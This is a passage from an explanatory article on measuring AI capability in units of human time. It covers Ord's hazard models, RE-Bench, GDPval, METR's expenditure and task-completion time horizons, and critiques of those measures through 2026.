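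The exception was tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose with length. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in advance to expect the relationship to hold beyond the roughly 30 hours that METR's tasks cover. Ngo's scale extends to a year, so its upper part depends on extrapolation.

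The link between task length and difficulty is weaker in some other fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) considers human time too weak a guide if doubling task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for most models. On METR's original software tasks, the factor was about 1.8. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) found that success declined only gently with length on job tasks that experienced workers judged.

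### Ord's constant-hazard model

Ngo's reasons do not predict how quickly success should fall as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a human would need rather than the agent's own running time. The hazard, a term from survival analysis (the statistics of how long things last), is the chance of failing at the next moment, given success so far.

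Suppose a task consists of n equal steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q, and one mistake ruins the whole. If mistakes are independent, it succeeds with probability q^n. Making the steps very short gives the general form, where λ is the hazard per minute and t is the task length:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Success therefore falls exponentially, as the number of undecayed atoms in a radioactive sample does. A time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, so the horizon for a success rate p comes from solving e^(−λT) = p:

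T(p) = −ln p / λ

The hazard cancels when one horizon is divided by another, so the ratio is the same for every agent:

T(80%) / T(50%) = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.223 / 0.693 ≈ 0.32

An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time should complete 19-minute tasks 80% of the time. It should complete two-hour tasks 25% of the time, because doubling the length squares the probability of success. To succeed 99% of the time, it would need tasks about 52 seconds long.

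The model may explain why an agent that can do one day's work cannot always do two. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this model, long tasks are harder because they offer more chances to fail, even though no single part is harder than the parts of a short task. Ord took the model's good fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

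It also bears on whether splitting up a project makes it easier. Cutting a one-hour task into six ten-minute pieces doesn't help by itself, because the agent still has to complete all six, but checking each piece does. In the example above, the agent completes each ten-minute piece about 89% of the time. If someone checks each piece and the agent can retry a failed one once, with the same chance of success, the probability of finishing the hour's work rises from 50% to about 93%. In practice, retries probably help less than this, because an agent that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same system on the same software task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

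### How well the model has fitted

Ord first compared his ratio of 0.32 with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested at the time. Its 50% horizon was 59 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close given the noise in the data. His exponential curves also fitted the results for six agents about as well overall as METR's curves, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two.

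The model fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would imply a success rate of roughly 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also pointed out that the results combined people of different ability, which can produce the same pattern.

Hamilton (2026) then tested a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, in which the hazard can change during a task:

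S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model he tested. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption that the hazard is constant. The table compares the ratios these formulas imply with those from METR's data.

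| Case | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 0.32 |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Weibull curve, κ = 0.37 (humans) | 0.05 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, figures of 2025 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, figures of March 2026 | 0.36 |
| Average slope of METR's original curves | 0.20 |

The two rows for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe the same model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that by March 2026 METR's estimates had changed to about 55 and 20 minutes. This moved the ratio from below Ord's prediction to above it. The ratio depends heavily on how the analyst draws the curve. METR (2026) warned in January that its 50% and 80% horizons are not fully independent, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. In March, METR (2026) added that most reasonable changes to the method lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones. A single model's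 ratio is therefore weak evidence for or against a constant hazard.

The formulas' estimates differ much more at high success rates. Hamilton's curve fits the data about as well as METR's, but Ord notes that it can give a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long as METR's does. Employers who need very reliable work therefore cannot tell from these results how long a task they could safely give to an AI.

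Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, analysed 3,840 AI attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve partly by programming. They took the human time from the five fastest solvers. After they grouped the attempts, an exponential decline in AI success as human time increased accounted for 92% of the variation in the typical case, which moderately supports Ord's original formula. But grouping smooths out differences between individual problems, so the good fit doesn't show that every problem carries the same hazard per minute.

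Differences between tasks can also make a constant hazard look like a falling one, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The agent then succeeds on 75% of 10-minute tasks and 52% of 40-minute tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a 75% success rate at 10 minutes would imply 31% at 40 minutes. The hazard seems to fall only because nearly all the successes at 40 minutes come from the easier kind of task.

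In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that Hamilton's result cannot rule this out, and that no curve of success against task length could show that the hazard falls within a task. Repeated runs provide more information. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally tricky two-hour task, so the share of one-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should equal the share of two-hour tasks on which a single run succeeds. If the hazard rises during a task, the two-hour run is riskier than the two one-hour runs combined, and the first share should be larger.

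In METR's original data, the first share was larger than a constant hazard predicts for all five of the leading models, which suggests a rising hazard. In the updated data, the same was true of three of the five leading models on which Zhao could run the strictest version of the test. But when he used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, the result was not clear for any of the ten leading models. He found no clear sign of a falling hazard in any of his main analyses. His test assumes, among other things, that the mix of easy and tricky tasks is the same at every length, which he cannot confirm from the data. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, though Zhao says he checked it.

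Even a clear link between task length and difficulty for AI would have two possible explanations. Mistakes may build up as an agent works, as Ngo's argument about drift predicts, or tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for AI from the start. Staying on course would be the main obstacle only in the first case. Zhao proposes separating the two explanations by running agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several different lengths.

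## Contests between AI and experts on the same task

The most direct way to test whether an AI system beats experts is to give both the same task and compare the results. Since 2024, researchers have done this for machine-learning research and office work. Measuring t as a time budget also requires varying the experts' time limit, which only some of these contests do.

### Where two curves cross

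Suppose a tester scores an expert's and an AI system's work on the same task after one hour, two hours, four hours and so on. The numbers below are invented.

| Hours allowed | Expert's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 45 | 48 |
| 8 | 65 | 54 |
| 16 | 80 | 58 |
| 32 | 90 | 60 |

The AI is ahead after four hours and behind after eight. If both scores rise steadily in between, the expert overtakes the AI just before five hours, and so wins only when the time limit is longer than that. Such a crossover happens when the AI starts faster but gains less from extra time.

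The crossing point is a cautious estimate of the catch-up time, the time experts need to match the system's result. Write H(t) for the expert's score after time t and A(t) for the AI's. The curves cross at the time T where:

H(T) = A(T)

Under Ngo's definition, the AI may keep working until it reaches its best possible score, A_max. The catch-up time T′ is the time at which:

H(T′) = A_max

T′, the time the expert needs to reach A_max, is never shorter than T, because A_max is at least as high as A(T). In the example, if the AI never gets past 60, the expert catches up after seven hours, not five. The gap between the two times is small if the AI has almost stopped improving by the time the curves cross.

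A full estimate of t, the median catch-up time, would require the median expert's curve for each task in a fair sample of cognitive tasks. If the AI were still ahead on a task at the longest time limit tested, the tester would know only that the catch-up time for that task was longer than that limit.

Drawing these curves requires graded scores. If the tester had recorded only whether each result reached a pass mark of 50, the expert and the AI would have identical records, failing at four hours and passing at eight, and the expert's 30-point lead at the end would not be recorded. METR's time horizon relies on this kind of marking. In July, METR (2026) acknowledged that pass-or-fail marking loses information when richer scores are available, and argued that continuous scores can reveal a difference between two models in fewer runs.

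### RE-Bench and the limit on the AI's time

In November 2024, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark), which compares AI agents with human experts under different time limits. It consists of seven machine-learning research tasks, such as speeding up a program that trains a language model. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The best AI agents scored higher than the experts when both had a total of two hours per task. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

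The AI had the same time limit as the people, unlike in Ngo's definition. This can only make the estimate of t shorter, for the reason given above. Other features of the design could make it longer. The experts' two-hour results were taken partway through eight-hour attempts, when they had no reason to have anything finished. Experts who knew they had only two hours would probably have chosen a quicker approach and scored higher, so the AI's early lead may be partly due to the experts' work being unfinished.

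The 32-hour result has a different problem, because nobody worked for 32 hours. It is the best of several separate eight-hour attempts, so it describes several people working independently. One person with 32 hours could build on the first day's work, but could also spend the whole time on a bad idea. Ngo's scale includes groups of n people, but those people work together.

AI agents can also split a long time budget into many short attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such a test on five of the seven tasks, leaving out two that need internet access. Google gave its model 16 attempts of two hours each, or 32 hours in total, and generally counted only the best. Google used the average instead on a task where the model could not see its scores and so could not have known which attempt to submit.

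Repeated attempts bring diminishing returns, which helps explain why the AI's curve flattens. Suppose an attempt is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100. A single attempt averages 50, the best of four averages 80, and the best of 16 averages 94, so the first fourfold increase adds 30 points and the second adds 14. An agent that could use the extra hours to improve a single solution might not face this limit.

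Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 models on two of the five tasks and about the same on the other three. Its overall score was still well below Google's alert threshold, but Google set that threshold to warn of a system that could automate the work of any of its AI research teams, so a model could fall short of it and still beat the experts of 2024. According to thezvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported further gains in machine-learning research for its next model but called it too inconsistent.

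RE-Bench is the closest of these contests to the budget reading because it has several experts per task, a graded score and more than one time limit. But its seven tasks all come from one field, and averaging over them can hide large differences between tasks, as with Gemini's uneven gains.

### GDPval and experts without a fixed limit

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work but has no time limits to vary. It includes 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and journalism, from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. OpenAI chose occupations that account for a large share of wages and consist mostly of work on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created 1,320 tasks based on their own work. A typical task is to produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation, often with reference files provided.

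Experts estimated that the tasks take them about seven hours on average, and other professionals checked the estimates. A few very long tasks raise the average considerably. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 404 minutes (about 6.7 hours) in their cost analysis and 9.5 hours in their task summary. Half of these tasks take five hours or less.

For each comparison, a professional from the same occupation read the request and ranked the AI's work against the human expert's without knowing which was which. This took over an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles, and xAI's Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Quality was also partly a matter of taste, since two professionals who graded the same work agreed only about 71% of the time. Random disagreement pushes win rates towards 50%, which makes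 the weaker side look better than it is.

The best model in the first results was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work graders judged better than or as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. Epoch AI explains that the public leaderboard lists wins alone separately from wins plus ties. Only wins count under Ngo's definition.

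GDPval also shows how much harder it is to beat an expert than to produce usable work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review the cases in which GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but the expert's was stronger. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the reviewer disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. Many of these losses would have counted as successes if the work had only needed to be usable.

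On the budget reading, GDPval provides only one point on each task's human curve, because the experts took as long as they needed and submitted a single result. If an AI loses to a report that took five hours, the expert could have caught up with it at any point in those five hours. If the AI wins, the expert would have needed more than five hours to catch up, but nobody knows how much more. Drawing the curve would require experts to submit versions at several fixed time limits, with separate comparisons for each version.

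GPT-5 performed better when Patwardhan and colleagues had it reason more before answering. A prompt to check its work carefully raised its win rate by another five percentage points. GDPval therefore provides a partial curve of performance against effort for AI but none for people, whereas Ngo's definition requires a curve for people and not for AI.

AI win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer, and were highest for tasks of up to two hours. Because the tasks at each length were different, the results only show how win rates vary with task length. They don't show whether an expert given two hours for an eight-hour task would lose to the AI.

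A win rate near 50% on GDPval does not mean that a system is close to beating most experts on most tasks, because GDPval compares the AI with only one expert's work on each task. The tasks are also easier than real work in one respect, because the request supplies all the necessary context. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and had trouble identifying the context it needed.

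Later results are harder to compare with human performance. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* uses the 220 public tasks but ranks models by Elo rating, which scores each model by its results against the others. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first, with a rating of 1890. This rating measures how Opus 4.8 compares with other models, not how often it would beat a professional. The 47.6% is also a poor guide to how AI does on other paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on remote work, Scale Labs lists a top score of only 21.25, for the newer Claude Opus 5.5. The two tests use different tasks and scoring rules, so their scores are not directly comparable.

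### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing AI agents and human experts by money spent rather than time, because an hour of an agent's time can cost far more or less than an hour of an expert's, depending on how many computers the agent uses. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement on a task. The agent achieves more than the human on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget can include wages, the cost of running the AI, and the cost of computing power that either side uses for experiments.

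METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. The training time fell from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026, over 82 successive records. In an earlier note, METR (2026) noted that a long public record like this shows roughly how much human effort the progress took. A tester can then estimate the human curve without hiring experts to repeat the work.

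METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors about six of their records. They recalled spending 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussion, and raised these estimates by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours per 1%. At an assumed wage of $150 an hour that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. For a budget of c dollars, the human curve is then a straight line:

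speed-up = (c / 2,500) × 1%

METR then ran six AI models, each starting from the 78th record, for up to five days and $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, and the other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon and a final speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a final speed-up of about 1%.

These results give a value of t for this one task. At $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. The catch-up time for Opus 4.8's final result is about 25 hours at METR's rate. The two figures are close because the agent gained little after the curves crossed.

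Running the agent twice does not double the speed-up. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so further spending brings little once an agent has found most of them, while people go on finding other kinds. The agents mostly adjusted numerical settings, whereas human contributors more often changed the model's architecture or the way the system runs. If METR is right, an agent's result depends on what other agents have already found. The 78th record included some improvements found by agents, which probably made the measured horizons shorter.

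### How reliable the horizons are

Graded scores can reflect luck as well as skill. Training times vary slightly from run to run, so an agent that tests hundreds of versions will find some that look faster by chance. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. METR reran every apparent improvement at least 40 times, and the gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared.

Some of the real gains were also of little use. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two strongest models' ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only because the agent had fitted them to the exact target. The headline horizons don't account for this review, so they are too long if "beats" means producing work that an expert would accept.

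The largest uncertainty is the cost of human progress. METR recalculated the horizons of the two strongest models under other assumptions:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Lowering the assumed cost from $2,500 to $1,000 makes Opus 4.8's horizon about 27 times shorter and puts it behind GPT-5.5. METR expected the speed-up at the crossing point to be more stable than the horizon. Opus 4.8's speed-up is stable at the two higher costs, at 1.3% and 1.4%, but falls to about 0.1% at the lowest. The catch-up time changes less abruptly, from about 10 hours at the lowest cost to 25 and 100 hours at the others, because it depends only on the agent's final result.

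The contributors' records show why the human time needed for a speed-up is hard to estimate. One record took five hours and brought a 1.3% speed-up, while another took 16 hours and brought 0.3%, a range of roughly 4 to 53 hours per 1%. The estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas. His first record took him about 70 hours, mostly to learn how the project worked, but his last took only ten minutes. The human curve would therefore look very different for an expert who had never seen NanoGPT, and Ngo's definition does not specify how familiar with the task the experts should be.

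METR's human line also represents unusually productive people, not the median expert Ngo has in mind. Ten of the 38 record-setters account for 90% of the total speed-up, and the data leave out anyone who tried and failed to set a record. Many qualified researchers might achieve nothing in 25 hours on a program that others have already improved 78 times, so Opus 4.8 could beat most experts at this task for longer than its horizon suggests.

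The speedrun is also only one problem, with a single number to improve, which much research lacks. METR tested the agents working alone, but researchers often use AI as an assistant, and a person with an agent might do better than either alone. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* points out that the tests left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

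The method works only while agents' returns diminish faster than people's. METR considered this a good description of agents in mid-2026, but the evidence it cited came from older systems tested on RE-Bench and PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published AI research. If an agent stayed ahead of people at every budget, the curves would never cross and the agent would have no expenditure horizon. METR says that if this happened across all leading AI research, many definitions would count AI research as automated. Testers could still measure what each further 1% costs an agent, but on Ngo's scale they could report only that t was longer than any limit they had tried.

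## The task-completion time horizon as a stand-in for t

A tester who wants to find out when an expert overtakes an AI system needs the expert's results at several time limits on every task. METR's time horizon needs only one number per task, the time a skilled person takes to complete it, so it is practical for suites of a hundred tasks or more. It has become the best-known measure of AI progress in units of human time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method and credited Ngo with proposing this kind of comparison.

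A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would need, not how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa and colleagues started with 170 automatically scored tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a METR collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were the RE-Bench tasks, each counted as eight hours long. The other 66 were new tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, included so that the suite could also measure early models such as GPT-2. One three-second task is to pick out the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for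 testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

People then attempted most of the tasks. These baseliners had about five years of relevant experience on average, and their more than 800 recorded attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts only. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, for example, the geometric mean is two hours, because two is twice one and half of four. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

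Each model attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR set a pass mark meant to represent human performance. For RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to task length. METR uses a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1:

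p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match the model's passes and fails. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that a long series of crossword puzzles cannot dominate the result. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. For any other success rate p, the horizon is:

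T(p) = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Unlike in Ord's constant-hazard model, the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons can differ from model to model, because β can.

METR uses the bootstrap to estimate how much the result depends on the particular tasks and runs. It draws task families at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within each family and runs within each task in the same way, and fits the curve again. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

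### A worked example

On the original suite, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Two points are enough to fix the curve, so simple arithmetic gives the rest. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and therefore:

β = ln 4 / log₂(289 / 27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

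Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.41), or about two thirds. Eight hours is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the odds at that length are about 0.74 to 1, or a 43% chance of success.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives a similar pair of horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The same calculation gives a steeper curve, with a β of about 0.56. The table shows the success rates that the two curves imply. They are arithmetic from the published horizons, not measured rates.

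| Task length | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 78% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 26% |
| 32 hours | 25% | 10% |

Opus 4.5 has more than twice GPT-5's 50% horizon, but the two models are almost level on half-hour tasks, and GPT-5 is slightly ahead on the shortest ones. On these figures, someone who needed short jobs done reliably would have had little reason to prefer Opus 4.5. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so the formula's result in the last row is for a length that nobody has tested.

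The interval around the 289-minute estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes (about 21 hours). METR thought the high upper end was probably noise from limited data.

A model's 50% horizon is also a weak guide to whether it will succeed on any single task. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to its horizon. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

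### What replaces each part of Ngo's definition

The time horizon follows the length reading of t, because each task has its own length and nobody varies the experts' time limit. The table compares the parts of Ngo's definition with what METR measures.

| t-AGI | METR's time horizon |
|---|---|
| Most cognitive tasks | About half of the tasks of a given length in a suite of mainly software and research work |
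| Beats | Reaches a fixed pass mark |
| Most human experts | An average of the baseliners who passed |
| Given time t | The time those baseliners turned out to need |
| The system may take as long as it likes | Each run has a limit on time and on the amount of text the model can process |

The two measures are closest when tasks are scored only as pass or fail. Suppose a task's length, the geometric mean of successful baseliners' times, is two hours. Completion times are roughly log-normal, so the geometric mean is close to the median, and about half of the successful baseliners needed more than two hours. With a two-hour limit, a model that passed would have beaten that half and everyone who would have failed anyway. A model with a two-hour horizon passes about half of such tasks, so it is close to Ngo's threshold of beating a majority of experts on a majority of tasks, provided that the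 tasks are all two-hour software tasks.

When quality varies above the pass mark, the measures can disagree completely. Suppose the pass mark is 60 and three experts score 65, 75 and 85 after two hours. A model that always scores 62 passes every task but beats none of the experts. Conversely, if the pass mark is 80 and the experts have reached only 40, 50 and 60 after two hours, a model that scores 70 fails the task but beats all three. On GDPval, GPT-5 often produced acceptable work that still lost to the expert's, much like the model that scores 62.

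The choice of tasks makes a larger difference. If software and research made up a fifth of all cognitive tasks, a system could pass software tasks of any length and still not be a t-AGI for any t, because it might lose to human experts on the rest. Kwa and colleagues forecast when AI would reach a one-month horizon, partly because of Ngo's description of a 1-month AGI, but they note in a footnote that their forecasts concern software tasks and "not 1-month AGI". They add that a system with a one-month horizon on software may still be quite capable in general, since models that are good in one area have usually been good in others.

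The AISafety.info explainer blurs the distinction by using METR's doubling time as the growth rate of t, though it does not use METR's horizons as values of t. Using only the rate is easier to defend, because METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A growth rate measured on software could then be roughly right for t even if the software horizon were a hundred times as long as t.

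METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. The parts of a long task must be connected, as when someone debugs a complex system and each repair exposes a new fault. Newman's scale has a similar rule, and Ngo's needs one too, since his argument about coherence applies only to connected work.

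### The series from 2025 to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated horizons from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The longest horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with an uncertainty interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" reports more confidence in the growth rate than in any single horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so a suite with unusually easy tasks makes every model look better. If the tasks are too easy or too hard by a similar factor at every length, all the horizons shift up or down without the growth rate changing much.

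In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved the tests to different software. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with their 95% intervals.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
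| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The older model's horizon fell and those of the newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. The models had not changed, and METR thought the likely reason was that the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new software had a smaller effect overall, but on the original tasks it raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered the one for Opus 4.5 from 289 to 270.

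METR revised its estimates again on 3 March 2026 to correct a mistake in its regularization, a penalty in the fitting procedure that discourages extreme curves. The same model's quoted horizon can therefore differ between months, and a comparison between models is sound only if both figures come from the same version.

By this time, the best models failed few of the tasks in METR's suite. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned that the description of the estimate as "extremely noisy" was meant seriously. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, likewise wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she did not take the figure literally. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted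 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next large update, came out on 20 November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added tasks with much longer estimated human times, as well as more open-ended ones, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, and the working week is a round number.

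A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year, compared with a little over three for the original seven months. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days that METR gave in January for models since 2024 and almost equal to the 109 days on the original suite. The new rate alone therefore does not show that progress sped up during 2026. Since January's estimate differed between task suites, some of any difference between versions probably comes from the tasks.

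### Too few long tasks

The upper end of a model's curve depends on the tasks the model fails. If a model passes nearly every task, a curve that falls just beyond the longest task fits about as well as one that falls much later, which is why Opus 4.6's interval extended to 66 hours.

A test of GPT-6 Astra on a different suite shows how large the effect can be. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results for the model when it had to answer without first writing out a chain of thought. The suite had few long tasks, and the fitted 50% horizon was 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with lengths from 2 to 96 hours and assuming, without new tests, that Astra would fail all of them lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes.

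The shortage of tasks predates the 16-hour notice. In December 2025, Shashwat Goel pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original suite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet its horizon was 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and this pulled the whole curve down. Goel suspected that Anthropic had deliberately avoided training the model on cybersecurity, in which case the horizon partly reflected the company's safety policy.

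Goel also worried that developers could raise their models' horizons, on purpose or by accident. METR had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, many of which cover cybersecurity and machine learning, and AI companies train their models heavily in these areas for commercial reasons. With so few tasks in the range, passing one or two more can lengthen a horizon considerably. Goel did not claim that any company had done this deliberately. The concern still weakens the case for using the horizon as a stand-in for t, because a fair sample of cognitive tasks would include many that developers have no particular reason to train for.

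The essay's third criticism was that the exponential trend might come from the logistic formula itself. Goel could reproduce the trend from each model's overall score, without knowing which tasks the model had passed. A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that other curves give the same trend. The researcher attributed it to the tasks being spread roughly evenly over doublings of length and the models' scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter had estimated horizons from nearby tasks only, without assuming an overall curve, and found wider intervals but a similar trend. Goel then largely accepted that the choice of curve did not matter.

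A doubled horizon can reflect a small increase in the share of tasks a model passes. From one second to 30 hours is about 17 doublings, so if tasks were spread evenly across those doublings, each one would mean passing about six percentage points more of the suite. One commenter in the exchange gave overall scores of 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Opus 4.5, a gap that corresponds to roughly a doubled horizon, but doubted that Opus 4.5 was in any ordinary sense twice as good a software engineer. Likewise, a 2-hour AGI on Ngo's scale need not be twice as capable as a 1-hour AGI, because the unit of time describes the tasks rather than an amount of ability.

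METR accepted that it needed more long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says most tasks in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest. According to a reply under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, the human baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years of work, which helps explain why long timed tasks remain scarce. The added tasks therefore narrowed the statistical interval but made the horizon depend more on estimated task lengths, and the bootstrap does not include the uncertainty in those estimates.

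### Whether 50% is too low a bar

When Mythos Preview reached the top of the chart, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had broken METR's graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it had done so only at a success rate of 50%. He considers unreliability the central problem of generative AI, and a graph based on a 50% success rate does not address it. He added that the same tasks still left plenty of room for improvement if the required success rate was 80% or 95%.

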